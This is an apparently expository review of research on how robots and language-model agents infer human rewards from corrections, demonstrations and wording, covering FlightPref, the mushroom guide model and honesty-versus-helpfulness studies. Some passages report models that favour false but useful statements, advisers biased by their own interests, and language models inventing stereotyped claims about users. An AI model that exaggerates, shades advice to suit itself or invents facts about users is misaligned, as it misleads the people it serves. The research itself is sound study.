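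In the rug example, the switch-off alone gave a 59% probability that the person cared only about the rug. Suppose the robot knows that the person could have used any of the three sentences instead of switching it off, and that β₀ = 2. Someone who cares about both the goal and the rug would speak 83% of the time, since "Go around the rug to the goal" gets them everything they want. The other two types are nearly indifferent between speaking and using the switch. The probability that the person cares only about the rug therefore rises to 75%.

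Jeon and colleagues tested this in a gridworld with lava, where a simulated person could either correct the robot's route or switch it off. On one map, every possible correction led through the lava, so switching the robot off was best. A robot that took the unused corrections into account became more certain that lava was bad. On another map, the person corrected the robot when they could have switched it off, and the robot learned that reaching the goal mattered. In new environments, the robot that learned from the meta-choice had lower regret than one that ignored it, and its advantage grew with β₀.

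However, the robot has to know how deliberately the person chooses a kind of feedback. When the simulated person chose at random and the robot treated that choice as informative, regret was high. When the person chose with some care, a wrong value of β₀ made little difference. Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer to ignore the meta-choice if a person seems to be bad at it. People also shout at robots for ordinary reasons unrelated to the reward, such as standing too far away to reach the switch.

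### Guessing the choice set wrongly

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger bag. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

To measure the damage, the experiments simulated people giving demonstrations in gridworlds with lava to a robot that assumed the wrong choice set. Regret here is the reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the real set. "Overlapping" means that each set contained options the other lacked.

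| Robot's assumed set, compared with the real one | Could the person give the best demonstration? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger | Yes | −0.04 |
| Overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Larger | No | 0.228 |
| Overlapping | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake usually didn't change what the robot did. Negative regret means the mistake happened to help. The first two rows mirror each other exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel out on average if the person would give the same demonstration from either set.

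The worst single case in the last row had a regret of 24.7. The person had only bad demonstrations to choose from and gave the least bad one. That demonstration was the worst in the set the robot assumed the person was choosing from, so the robot concluded that the person wanted the opposite of what they wanted.

More ordinary mistakes can also lead to high regret. In another test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people tend to when something is called a goal. The robot interpreted the person's choice as if they had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. This error alone led to a regret of 0.666.

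Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large choice set. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee, but can't avoid spilling at least three quarters of it. A robot that assumes the person could have kept the cup level will infer that they wanted to spill it. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, if the person is perfectly rational, a robot that assumes too many options can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that assumes too few will at worst learn nothing.

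The paper's method compares each demonstration only with clumsier or simpler versions of itself. In a study with ten students and three tasks, it recovered the intended reward more accurately than standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes people can demonstrate anything.

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. In Freedman and colleagues' results, assuming too many options does harm when the person couldn't give the best demonstration, which is the situation Jonnavittula and Losey consider. With only 24 runs in each row, the differences between the smaller averages could easily be due to chance. The case for assuming fewer options looks stronger for assistive robots with difficult controls.

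Neither study tested language, but the same problem arises there. If the person who said "Go to the goal" had never noticed the rug, "Go around the rug to the goal" was not a real option for them. The correct posterior is then the earlier one, 47% for goal only, and a robot that moves to 54% wrongly treats the failure to mention the rug as evidence of what the speaker wants.

Sentences also have endless paraphrases. Adding "Head for the goal" to the original pair of sentences lowers the probability of goal only from 47% to 42%, although the new sentence means the same as one already in the set. The formula counts it as a separate option, so the result depends on how many paraphrases the designer happened to list.

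*QuickLAP* (2025), which combines language with physical corrections, does not list possible sentences, on the grounds that modelling how people produce free-form speech is infeasible. One language model identifies which features an utterance is about, and another estimates how their weights should change. The robot then treats this estimated change as its evidence. This method can handle any sentence, but the robot no longer compares what the person said with what they could have said, so it can't learn from an omission, as the rug example requires.

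### What uniform grounding leaves out

Even with the right set of sentences, the robot has to decide what each one stands for. Uniform grounding amounts to assuming that the speaker expects the robot to pick at random among all the courses of action that fit the sentence. Suppose the map has nine routes across the rug for every one around it. "Go to the goal" then has an expected reward of 0.1, instead of 0.5, for someone who cares about both the goal and the rug. The posterior probability that the speaker cares only about the goal rises from 54% to 70%, even though the speaker and the sentence are the same. On a real map, most of the routes that fit an instruction are pointless detours that no speaker has in mind.

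Jeon and colleagues allow for other distributions, and one that favours sensible routes would avoid much of this. But under any grounding of this kind, speakers choose words only for the behaviour they produce. Lin and colleagues argue that speakers also choose them to reveal their preferences.

### One β or several?

When the robot combines different kinds of feedback, their β values also determine how much each kind counts. A person may answer comparisons almost perfectly but control a joystick badly. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with seven people, who answered comparisons and gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β to each person's demonstrations gave better results than assuming β = 1, but fitting it to their comparisons made little difference because their answers were already close to perfect. The benefit of fitting β was especially large when the robot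 could choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

The best kind of feedback to ask for also depends on β. Jeon and colleagues simulated a perfectly rational person and found that demonstrations were most useful at first and comparisons were most useful later, for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations if the person is unreliable at both, because a demonstration is a choice among many options, which gives an unreliable person more ways to do something uninformative.

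Baur and colleagues measured what happens when the robot overestimates β for one kind of feedback and gets the others right. In the cliff gridworld, overestimating β for comparisons lowered the combined system's score from 100 to 90, while overestimating it for demonstrations lowered the score to 38. The formula for demonstrations applies β to every action, so when β is too high, a single demonstration can make the robot far too confident.

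β may not even be constant within one kind of feedback. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers people who compare pairs of options with limited attention, so that some differences are easy to spot and others are hard. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. If people see at once that B beats C but struggle to tell A from C, a model with a single β can rank B above A, even though most people choose correctly in every pair. More comparisons of the same kind don't fix this. Xing proves that the choices alone can't separate how much better an option is from how easily people notice the difference.

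## What the wording reveals beyond the action requested

A customer is choosing between an expensive JetBlue flight and a cheap Delta flight. Saying "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight" would result in the same booking. In the reward-rational choice model, both phrases stand for that booking, so they have the same value to every customer and lead to the same posterior. A human travel agent would hear a difference, because someone who says "the JetBlue flight" probably likes the airline and may only be putting up with the price. Lin and colleagues build their booking agent around this difference.

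### Two routes from reward to words

In earlier systems that learned rewards from commands, the reward determines which action the person wants, and the action determines the words. Once the listener knows which flight the customer means, the words have nothing to add. Lin and colleagues keep this route and add a direct one from the reward to the words. Their speaker model is a mixture of the two:

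P(u | r, m) = α · P_action(u | r, m) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | r)

m is the menu of flights. P_action assumes that the customer picks a flight by the Boltzmann formula, then picks words that would lead a listener to that flight. P_reward is the probability that the customer would use these words to describe their tastes, whatever is on the menu. The weight α, which Lin and colleagues call nearsightedness, is how much the customer cares about getting this booking right rather than helping the agent with later ones.

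Suppose there are three equally common kinds of customer. One cares only about flying JetBlue, one only about flying expensively, and one only about flying cheaply. Customers always know which flight suits them, and they say "JetBlue", "expensive" or "cheap". When they describe their tastes, they use the word that fits them 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. The agent hears "JetBlue".

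| Speaker model | Likes JetBlue | Likes expensive flights | Likes cheap flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only (α = 1) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Reward only (α = 0) | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 65% | 30% | 5% |

The choice of flight rules out the bargain hunter, who would have wanted Delta. Only the word distinguishes between the other two, though by itself it wouldn't rule out the bargain hunter.

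The mixture leads to more cautious inferences than the idea behind it would. Lin and colleagues describe speakers whose words both get the right flight booked and reveal what they like. In the formula, however, each utterance does only one of these jobs, chosen at random with probabilities set by α. If every utterance had to do both, the agent could multiply the two probabilities. It would then be 89% sure that the customer likes JetBlue and would rule out the bargain hunter.

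### The flight-booking game

To test the model, Lin and colleagues collected a dataset called FlightPref. They paired crowd workers as customer and assistant and gave each customer a secret reward function with eight weights, each set at random to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Four of the weights were for airlines, and the rest were for price, number of stops, length of the longest stop and time to spare before a meeting.

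In the first round, the customer described the best of three flights. In up to five more rounds, each with new flights, the assistant could guess or ask for another description. A correct guess earned 25 points, asking lost 20, and a wrong guess lost 100. The workers received bonuses for points. The 813 games produced 2,568 utterances, from "jetblue one" to long lists of likes and dislikes.

The model uses two neural networks trained on these utterances. The listener network learned to pick out the flight a customer was describing, and the speaker network learned which utterances go with which weights. Both start from BERT, an earlier language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and score how well that list matches one computed from a flight or a set of weights. Many utterances describe a flight but give little information about the customer's tastes. During training, the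 speaker network therefore sorted utterances into those that described a flight and those that described rewards, and it learned about rewards mainly from the second group.

The speaker model also needs a list of other things the customer might have said. *QuickLAP* does not use one, but Lin and colleagues use a fixed list of short utterances from their training data.

### How much the wording added

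After each utterance, the agent updated its posterior and used the average weights to choose one flight from each of 1,000 new menus of three. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| What the agent uses | Accuracy on new menus |
|---|---|
| Action only (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Reward only (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| For comparison: three of the eight weights known exactly, the rest unknown | 60.2% |

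The full model beats the action-only model by 6.3 percentage points, a relative gain of 12%. Most of this gain comes from the direct link between reward and words, since the reward-only model already beats the action-only model by 5 points. Modelling the speaker also matters. Two variants that predict the weights directly from the words, without accounting for what else the customer could have said, score only 53.6% and 52.7%.

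The full model outperformed the action-only model no matter how many utterances the agents had heard, but its lead generally shrank as they heard more. Customers tended to mention their strongest likes and dislikes, so the first utterance was very informative and later ones often repeated it. Each new choice of flight, by contrast, depends on all the features at once. Actions therefore became more useful later in the game, and the full model's lead over the reward-only model was statistically significant only after five or more utterances.

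Some of the gap may come from the agent's errors in identifying actions. The listener network picked the right flight only 74% of the time, so the action-only model often learned from a flight the customer didn't want. When Lin and colleagues skipped the updates in which the listener was wrong, the full model's lead over the reward-only model after six utterances grew from about 2 points to 6. An agent whose customers click on the flight they want would not have this problem.

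Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested a simplified version of the task in which the assistant sees only the customer's choices. Their Bayesian agent's accuracy rose from 58% after one choice to 81% after five. The flights had only four features and the simulated customers never made mistakes, so these figures aren't comparable with Lin and colleagues', but they show that a Bayesian agent can learn a lot from choices alone if it sees them clearly. People playing the assistant improved only from 39% to 47%, which may be one reason customers explain themselves to human agents.

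The game also encouraged customers to be informative. The instructions asked them to imagine an assistant who would gradually learn their tastes, and the scoring rewarded them if the assistant succeeded. Lin and colleagues then evaluated their models on the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had understood each other best. The results are good evidence that wording reveals preferences when people want it to, but weaker evidence that it does so when someone is booking one flight in a hurry.

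### Words that only single out a flight

A customer who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue, or may be using the airline's name to identify a flight they want for other reasons. Lin and colleagues raise this case and leave it open. To estimate how much an agent could gain by telling the two apart, they test one that uses whichever of the action-only and reward-only models turns out to be more accurate in each round. It reaches 62.9%, 3.8 points more than the full model. This is an upper limit, because a real agent can't know in advance which model will be more accurate.

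Keith Donnellan drew the same distinction in *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966). A speaker uses a description referentially if it serves only to pick something out, and attributively if the speaker means whatever fits it. *Donnellan on the referential/atributive distinction and Russell’s theory of descriptions* (Speaks, 2005) discusses Donnellan's example of a command, "Bring me the book on the table." If the speaker and listener both have a particular book in mind, mentioning the table only helps to identify it. If they have been discussing whether someone has put a book on a delicate antique table, the book's being there is the reason for the command.

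One way to tell the two uses apart is to ask what the speaker would want if the description were wrong. Suppose the "JetBlue flight" is a Delta flight that the website has mislabelled. A customer who used the name only to point to the flight still wants it, while a customer who likes JetBlue wants a different one. Both customers say the same sentence. For Donnellan, the speaker's intention determines which use it is, so an agent can't tell by studying the words more closely.

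If both flights on the menu are with JetBlue, the airline's name doesn't help tell them apart, so a customer who mentions it is more likely to be stating a preference. The mixture model partly captures this. "JetBlue" favours the JetBlue fan over the customer who likes expensive flights by about 2.2 to 1 on the original menu, and by 2.6 to 1 when both flights are with JetBlue.

However, people also use unnecessary words for reasons unrelated to preference. *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions* considers someone who says "the yellow tomato" when only one tomato is in view. Tomatoes are usually red, so the colour may have caught the speaker's attention. Similarly, a customer who is indifferent to price could mention a low fare because it is unusual.

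*When redundancy is useful* (2019) models why speakers add words they don't strictly need. It points out that a listener who hears "the big purple stapler" will pick the same stapler whatever the reason for the extra adjective, as long as only one object fits. The reason matters when the listener also draws conclusions about what the speaker likes.

### What the customer leaves out

The learner in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) uses a simple rule to learn from omissions. After each utterance, it lowers the weights of all the features the teacher didn't mention.

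*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to comparisons. If someone prefers one mushroom to another and mentions only its colour and shape, the method infers that weight was irrelevant. It then creates a training example in which the two mushrooms swap weights and the preference stays the same. The omission could mean that the person never cares about weight, or only that weight made no difference between these two mushrooms. The paper adopts the second reading because it is more cautious.

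In the FlightPref data, each feature's weight had a four in five chance of being nonzero, so the average customer cared about more than six of the eight features. The instruction "Jetblue one" mentions only one. Caution is sensible because an agent that took the other seven to be irrelevant in general would usually be wrong about most of them.

Peng and colleagues tested their method on real utterances for 20 of the FlightPref reward functions. The method learned more accurate rewards from fewer examples than a standard method that uses only comparisons between flights. Not all of the gain came from omissions, because the method also used people's preferences about individual features. In simulations with mushrooms, its advantage was largest when only one of six features mattered, which is when an unmentioned feature is most likely to be irrelevant.

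### Reading too much into a label

Suppose a customer likes expensive flights but always names the airline, because it comes first on the screen. On three trips in a row, the expensive flight is JetBlue's and the customer says "JetBlue". With α = 0.5, the agent from the earlier example is then 91% sure that the customer likes JetBlue. If everyone uses airline names this way, the evidence still supports liking JetBlue and liking expensive flights equally. On the fourth trip, JetBlue is cheap and Delta is expensive, and the agent confidently books the wrong flight. An action-only agent would still be undecided and have a reason to ask.

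*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) finds a similar danger in simulations where the listener must guess the speaker's horizon, meaning how many future decisions the utterance is supposed to guide. A pragmatic listener who assumes a longer horizon than the speaker intended overgeneralises and earns less reward than a literal listener. The paper addresses this by having the listener infer the horizon together with the reward, which leads to more conservative conclusions. A booking agent could do the same with α, which Lin and colleagues fix at 0.5 for every customer.

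Inference can also make listeners do worse when the speaker has stated a preference outright. In Sumers and colleagues' experiments, inference substantially increased the reward listeners earned from instructions but slightly reduced what they earned from descriptions.

Human listeners adjust to the speaker. On hearing "the tall glass", people usually expect a shorter glass nearby. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reviews evidence that they don't make this inference when they doubt that the speaker chose the adjective for a reason. The experiments in *Talker-Specific Generalization of Pragmatic Inferences* show that listeners also learn each speaker's habits separately. After hearing someone leave out a size adjective that was needed, listeners expected the same person to leave out other adjectives, including colour adjectives.

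Language models seem to detect unreliable speakers without adjusting to them properly. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, gave three models instructions for building with blocks, some of which left out the blocks' colour or number. Matching the previous structure, the natural inference, was always right for one speaker but right in only 4 of 12 such instructions for the other. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10 and asking a question lost 5, so guessing was worthwhile only if it would be right at least 75% of the time. The best strategy was therefore to ask the second speaker for clarification and never the first. The models reported lower confidence with the unreliable speaker, but they either asked both speakers too many questions or guessed when they should have asked.

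Language models also draw conclusions about users from very little. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about a person and asked for personalised writing, such as a dating profile or a description of their flat. Depending on the model, between 35% and 49% of the claims about the person were stereotyped or invented. The tasks partly explain these high rates, since nobody could describe a stranger's flat from three facts, but the average was still 27% when the task was to choose a birthday gift. In a small follow-up with two invented users, most of the models kept adding guesses to their stored profiles, and the five that added the most removed at most 5% of their earlier guesses. The prompt had told them to preserve what was already there, but the designer of a booking assistant might well give the same instruction.

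## Teaching by instruction and teaching by description

A customer who wants a booking assistant to remember a lasting preference can say "I like JetBlue" instead of naming a flight. Sumers and colleagues ask when a speaker should tell a listener what to do and when to tell them what is good. Their answer depends on the horizon, the number of decisions the utterance has to guide.

### A guide, a forager and nine mushrooms

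In their mushroom example, a guide knows what each feature is worth and a forager doesn't. Green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2, while spots are worth 1, a solid colour 0 and stripes −1. The nine possible mushrooms therefore range from green spotted, worth 3, to blue striped, worth −3. The guide and the forager both see a patch of three different mushrooms. The guide speaks once, and the forager then picks one mushroom from this patch and one from each of H − 1 further patches that the guide can't see, where H is the horizon.

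The guide can give an instruction or a description. An instruction names one of the nine mushrooms. It is a partial policy, which specifies what to do in some situations but not others. If the named mushroom isn't in the patch, a literal forager picks at random. A description gives one feature a value between −2 and 2, as in "Blue is −2." A literal forager believes it, has no opinion about the other features, and picks by the Boltzmann formula with β = 3. Descriptions don't have to be true, so the guide could also say "Spots are +2."

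The guide values an utterance by the average reward it will bring per pick:

U = (1/H) · present reward + (1 − 1/H) · future reward

The present reward is the forager's expected reward from the visible patch, and the future reward is the average expected reward over all 84 possible patches of three. The guide then chooses an utterance using the Boltzmann formula.

Suppose the visible patch contains a red spotted mushroom (worth 1), a red solid one (0) and a blue striped one (−3). Here are the values of five things the guide could say.

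| Utterance | Present reward (H = 1) | Future reward | Value at H = 2 | Value at H = 4 | Value at H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the red spotted one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Spots are +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| "Spots are +2" (false) | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 1.08 |

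If the forager will pick only one mushroom (H = 1), the instruction is best. "Green is +2" would not help, because nothing in the patch is green and the forager would pick at random. The guide does best to mention spots at H = 2 and blue at H = 3 and 4. At H = 10, "Green is +2" is the best of the five options. Sumers and colleagues' simulated guide follows a similar sequence, from the red spotted mushroom to blue and finally to green.

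Instructions transfer poorly to other patches because any given mushroom grows in only a third of them. Even the instruction with the highest future reward, "Take the green spotted one," scores just 0.75. The description "Green is +2" helps the forager choose in every patch that contains both green mushrooms and others, which is three quarters of them.

### How much the size of the patch matters

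Sumers and colleagues repeated the simulation with a nearly perfect guide, starting from each of the 84 patches and using horizons (H) from 1 to 10. At H = 1, guides limited to instructions earned the forager 1.75 per pick, the average value of the best mushroom in a patch. Guides limited to descriptions did almost as well at H = 1 and much better at long horizons. According to the workshop version of the paper, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, guides who could do either gave only descriptions when H exceeded 2.

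Instructions and descriptions nearly tie at H = 1 because the patches are small. With only three mushrooms, the guide can often find a feature that singles out the best one, as "Spots are +2" does in the example. If all nine mushrooms were in the patch, an instruction would still get the forager the one worth 3, but "Green is +2" would leave the forager choosing among three green mushrooms, for an average of about 2. In further simulations, guides use instructions more as the number of options grows. Most real decisions involve more than three options, so instructions are probably more useful for one-off decisions than the main simulation suggests.

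The horizon measures the number of decisions, but a speaker can also leave the listener some freedom within a single decision. *Position: Natural Language Should Not Fully Replace Formal Languages* (2026) distinguishes two reasons for this. Someone who says "Take an apple or an orange" may not care which, or may have a preference and trust the listener to work it out. The first reason doesn't apply in the mushroom model, because the guide always has a preference.

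### Inferring the horizon from the utterance

A forager who wants to learn more than the literal meaning can invert the guide's choice with Bayes' rule. The method is close to inverse reward design, which treats a reward function written by a designer as evidence about what the designer intended. But the guide's choice also depends on H, which nobody announces in a real conversation, so the forager infers both and then sums over the possible horizons:

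P(r | u, s) ∝ Σ P(u | r, s, H) · P(H) · P(r)

where s is the visible patch and the sum runs over H.

Whether the guide gives an instruction or a description is evidence about the horizon. If the guide in the example chose among the five utterances in the table with β = 3, they would give the instruction 37% of the time at H = 1 and 5% of the time at H = 10. A forager who thought these two horizons equally probable would raise the probability of the short one to 89% after hearing the instruction. This calculation assumes the forager knows the guide's values. A real forager wouldn't, but the same reasoning applies when the forager averages over them.

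The inferred horizon then limits what the forager concludes about mushrooms in general. "Take the red spotted one" shows that this mushroom is better than the other two in the patch if the guide is thinking only about that patch, but it would suggest that red spotted mushrooms are worth looking for everywhere if the guide is thinking about ten patches. A description suggests a longer horizon, and the forager can also learn from the features it leaves out. After hearing "Green is +2," the forager concludes that spots and stripes are unlikely to be worth as much as 2 or as little as −2, because the guide would then have had a reason to mention them.

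### What human guides said

To test the model, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people as mushroom guides, 99 of whom passed the comprehension and attention checks. Those 99 each advised 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 utterances. Each tourist's itinerary had one visible patch and zero, one or three unknown ones, for a horizon of 1, 2 or 4 patches. The guides built their utterances from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions, and never found out what the tourists picked.

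The guides mostly gave instructions when H was 1 and descriptions when it was larger, as the model predicts. Nearly all used both. Sumers and colleagues then gave the utterances to several simulated listeners and measured how well each would do on an average patch, where picking at random earns 0 and picking perfectly earns 1.75. They also let the listeners learn by trial and error over 25 picks, starting from what the guide had said. Regret is the reward a listener lost over those picks compared with always picking the best mushroom available.

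| Listener | Future reward per pick | Regret over 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the true horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

A single sentence reduced regret by 16% even when the listener took it literally, and by 22% when the listener knew the horizon and drew inferences from the sentence. Fifty-seven percent of the instructions named a mushroom other than the green spotted one, usually because the named mushroom was the best one in the patch. The literal listener did worst of the listeners given advice, partly because it kept picking the named mushroom wherever that mushroom grew, even after learning from experience that something else was better.

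Surprisingly, a listener who infers the horizon earns slightly more than one who knows it. The difference is only 0.01, though statistically significant, and probably arises because people didn't follow the theory exactly. If a guide gives an instruction to a tourist with four patches to visit, a listener who knows that H = 4 will generalise from it too broadly, while a listener who infers the horizon will guess that the guide was thinking about the first patch. Knowing the horizon does better on regret, perhaps because inferring it leaves the listener less certain about the rewards.

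Sumers and colleagues chose the guide's β from the same utterances they used for the comparison, which could inflate the results. The effect is probably small, because the listener who infers the horizon earns between 0.92 and 0.94 for any β from 2 to 6.

### Exaggeration and honesty

The model makes one wrong prediction, that a guide who cares only about the forager's reward will exaggerate. In the table of utterances, the false "Spots are +2" scores higher than the true "Spots are +1" at every horizon because it makes the forager more decisive. The human guides could choose the same false utterances, but they almost always chose true ones.

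Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, had already found this tendency to exaggerate in simulations. A guide who tried to maximise the forager's reward in one patch told the truth only 36% of the time. The forager earned 1.28 in that patch, compared with 0.54 when the guide chose true statements at random. Across all patches, however, the forager's false beliefs reduced its reward to slightly less than 0.54. A guide who considered all nine mushrooms at once told the truth 53% of the time, or always if it was perfectly rational. A long horizon therefore gives guides some reason to be honest, but this can't explain why people were honest with tourists who visited only one patch.

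The simplest explanation is that people care about telling the truth as well as being useful. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, built a speaker model with both aims and tested it in two experiments. Participants pursued both, and when the two conflicted, they traded one off against the other instead of always putting the same one first. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, write the combined value as

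U = λ · usefulness + (1 − λ) · truthfulness

where usefulness is the listener's expected reward and truthfulness is 1 for a true utterance and −1 for a false one. With the present rewards from the table, a guide prefers "Spots are +1" to "Spots are +2" unless λ is above 0.90. But if those two statements were replaced by a choice between the false "Spots are +2" and the true but useless "Green is +2," the guide would choose the false one as soon as λ passed 0.55. Someone with a λ of 0.7 would thus tell a useful truth when there is one and bend the truth when there isn't. People do something similar when asked the time. They often round to the nearest five minutes, but not for someone who is setting a watch.

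Liu and colleagues also tested language models on the mushroom task. By default, GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, did not endorse false statements, however helpful they were, whereas people became more willing to endorse them as the benefit grew. When prompted to consider only helpfulness, the model behaved more like people do by default.

Honesty makes people's descriptions better evidence for a machine learner than they are in the 2022 model. After hearing "Spots are +1," that model's listener still thinks spots could well be worth 2, because a guide who cared only about rewards might have said the same thing. This helps explain why inference gained 0.42 per pick on the 1,203 instructions but lost 0.07 on the 1,569 descriptions. A listener who took descriptions at face value and drew inferences only from instructions would have averaged about 0.98, more than any listener in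 the experiment.

That advice would be unwise if the speaker had other interests. A guide who sells spotted mushrooms has a reason to overstate their value. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, model a listener who takes such motives into account. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and Amiri-Margavi (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave language models the role of an adviser whose interests differ from the listener's. The models' messages conveyed nearly all the information they had, but were shifted upwards by an amount that depended on their bias. A listener who knew the bias could largely correct the messages by subtracting the shift.

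### Assuming a teacher where there is none

The inferences from omissions and from the choice of utterance all assume that the speaker chose with the listener's future in mind. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies what happens when that assumption is wrong. Its examples involve demonstrations. In one, a robot sees someone walk along the pavement and wants to know whether the grass is off limits. If the grass is fine, a person who knows this and is just going somewhere is equally likely to take either route, while a person who is teaching would walk on the grass to show that it's fine. Starting from equal odds, a "literal" robot, which assumes nobody is teaching, becomes 67% sure that the grass is off limits. A "pedagogic" robot, which assumes the person is teaching, becomes certain of it, which is unjustified if the person was just going somewhere.

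Milli and Dragan prove that one of the two possible mismatches is never worse than the other. Write V(person, robot) for how well a pair does at a goal they share. Then

V(teaching, pedagogic) ≥ V(teaching, literal) ≥ V(not teaching, literal) ≥ V(not teaching, pedagogic)

The first step holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a teaching person. The second holds because a teaching person is trying to do well with a literal robot, and so does at least as well with one as someone who isn't teaching. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a person who isn't teaching. A robot that takes a teacher literally therefore does at least as well as one that looks for lessons in the behaviour of someone who isn't teaching.

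The ranking alone doesn't show that robots should be literal. If most people teach, a pedagogic robot could still do better on average, depending on how much it gains with teachers and loses with everyone else. Milli and Dragan therefore turned to data from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), in which 60 people moved through a grid with three colours of tile, each colour either safe or penalised. Half were told simply to score points, and the other half were told that a learner would watch them and then play for points too. The second group averaged 1.38 returns to places they had already visited, compared with 0.10 for the first, and often looped over safe tiles as if to point them out.

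Even so, the literal robot inferred the reward slightly more accurately than the pedagogic one from the people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't significant. One reason is that people vary, and the teaching model fitted only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so real people must also have departed from the teaching model in ways that Milli and Dragan couldn't identify.

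A mixture of the two models predicted the demonstrations much better than either alone, but it didn't make the pedagogic robot's inferences more accurate. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring what people want. Suppose a record contains three actions by people of type A and six by people of type B, and each type takes a certain ambiguous action a third of the time. If the robot's model has these frequencies right, the action is no evidence either way, so a robot that starts from even odds stays there. If the model wrongly has type B taking the action two thirds of the time, the robot favours B by 2 to 1, which happens to match the record. The error helps only because the robot's even prior is also wrong, since B's actions are twice as common in the record. With the right prior, the accurate model would give 2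 to 1 as well.

It is unclear how far this caution applies to language. People nearly always speak to help a listener, so the closest equivalent to someone who isn't teaching is a guide thinking only about the patch in view. All the guides were of this kind in the workshop paper's simulations of listeners who overgeneralised. In the experiment with human guides, though, the listener that always assumed H = 4 did better than the one that always assumed H = 1. About two thirds of the tourists were going on to other patches, so assuming some teaching was usually right. The safer default depends on how often people mean their words to apply more widely, and a listener who infers the horizon doesn't have to choose a default in advance.

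### Planning and longer exchanges

In the mushroom task, each pick is separate and the guide speaks only once. Sumers and colleagues name planning and dialogue as the next steps, and later work has covered parts of this.

In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) kept the separate picks but made the task harder. They trained pairs of neural networks, a teacher and a student, to play a similar game with coloured shapes. The teacher could send either two demonstrations or a message of ten symbols, whose meanings the networks learned during training. Demonstrations taught the student more about new situations when there were three colours and three shapes, but messages taught it more when there were four or more of each. The number of possible demonstrations grows rapidly as features are added, while the number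 of facts like "red is good" grows slowly. This supports the case for descriptions at long horizons and shows that their advantage doesn't depend on the vocabulary people already share.

Planning matters much more in *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 120 people played simple video games whose rules they had to discover, and each wrote advice for someone who had never played. The horizon was long, and the advice was mostly descriptive, as the mushroom model would predict. 88% of the messages explained how the game worked, and 64% explained how to win. The study had no short-horizon condition for comparison.

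Their artificial player uses Bayes' rule to combine the advice with its own experience of the game. Its speaker model is Llama 3.1 70B, a language model. For each candidate set of rules, the system describes the rules to Llama and calculates the probability that Llama would then write the exact advice received. The system doesn't need a list of what else the speaker could have said, because Llama already assigns a probability to every possible message. Human advice reduced the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the artificial player. Llama playing by itself didn't learn significantly faster with advice.

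About 11% of the human messages contained errors, and these could do lasting harm. In one game, a person and the artificial player both received a false warning that green blocks were dangerous. Both avoided the blocks for the first three rounds, so they could not discover that the warning was wrong. Other players touched the blocks five times on average over the same period. The artificial player also had trouble with some kinds of teaching, such as analogies ("orange is like terminator") and general strategies.

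Colas and colleagues' players want to learn the rules of a game, including how to win, rather than what the adviser wants them to do. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) stays closer to commands and models a speaker who briefly summarizes the next few steps of a plan.

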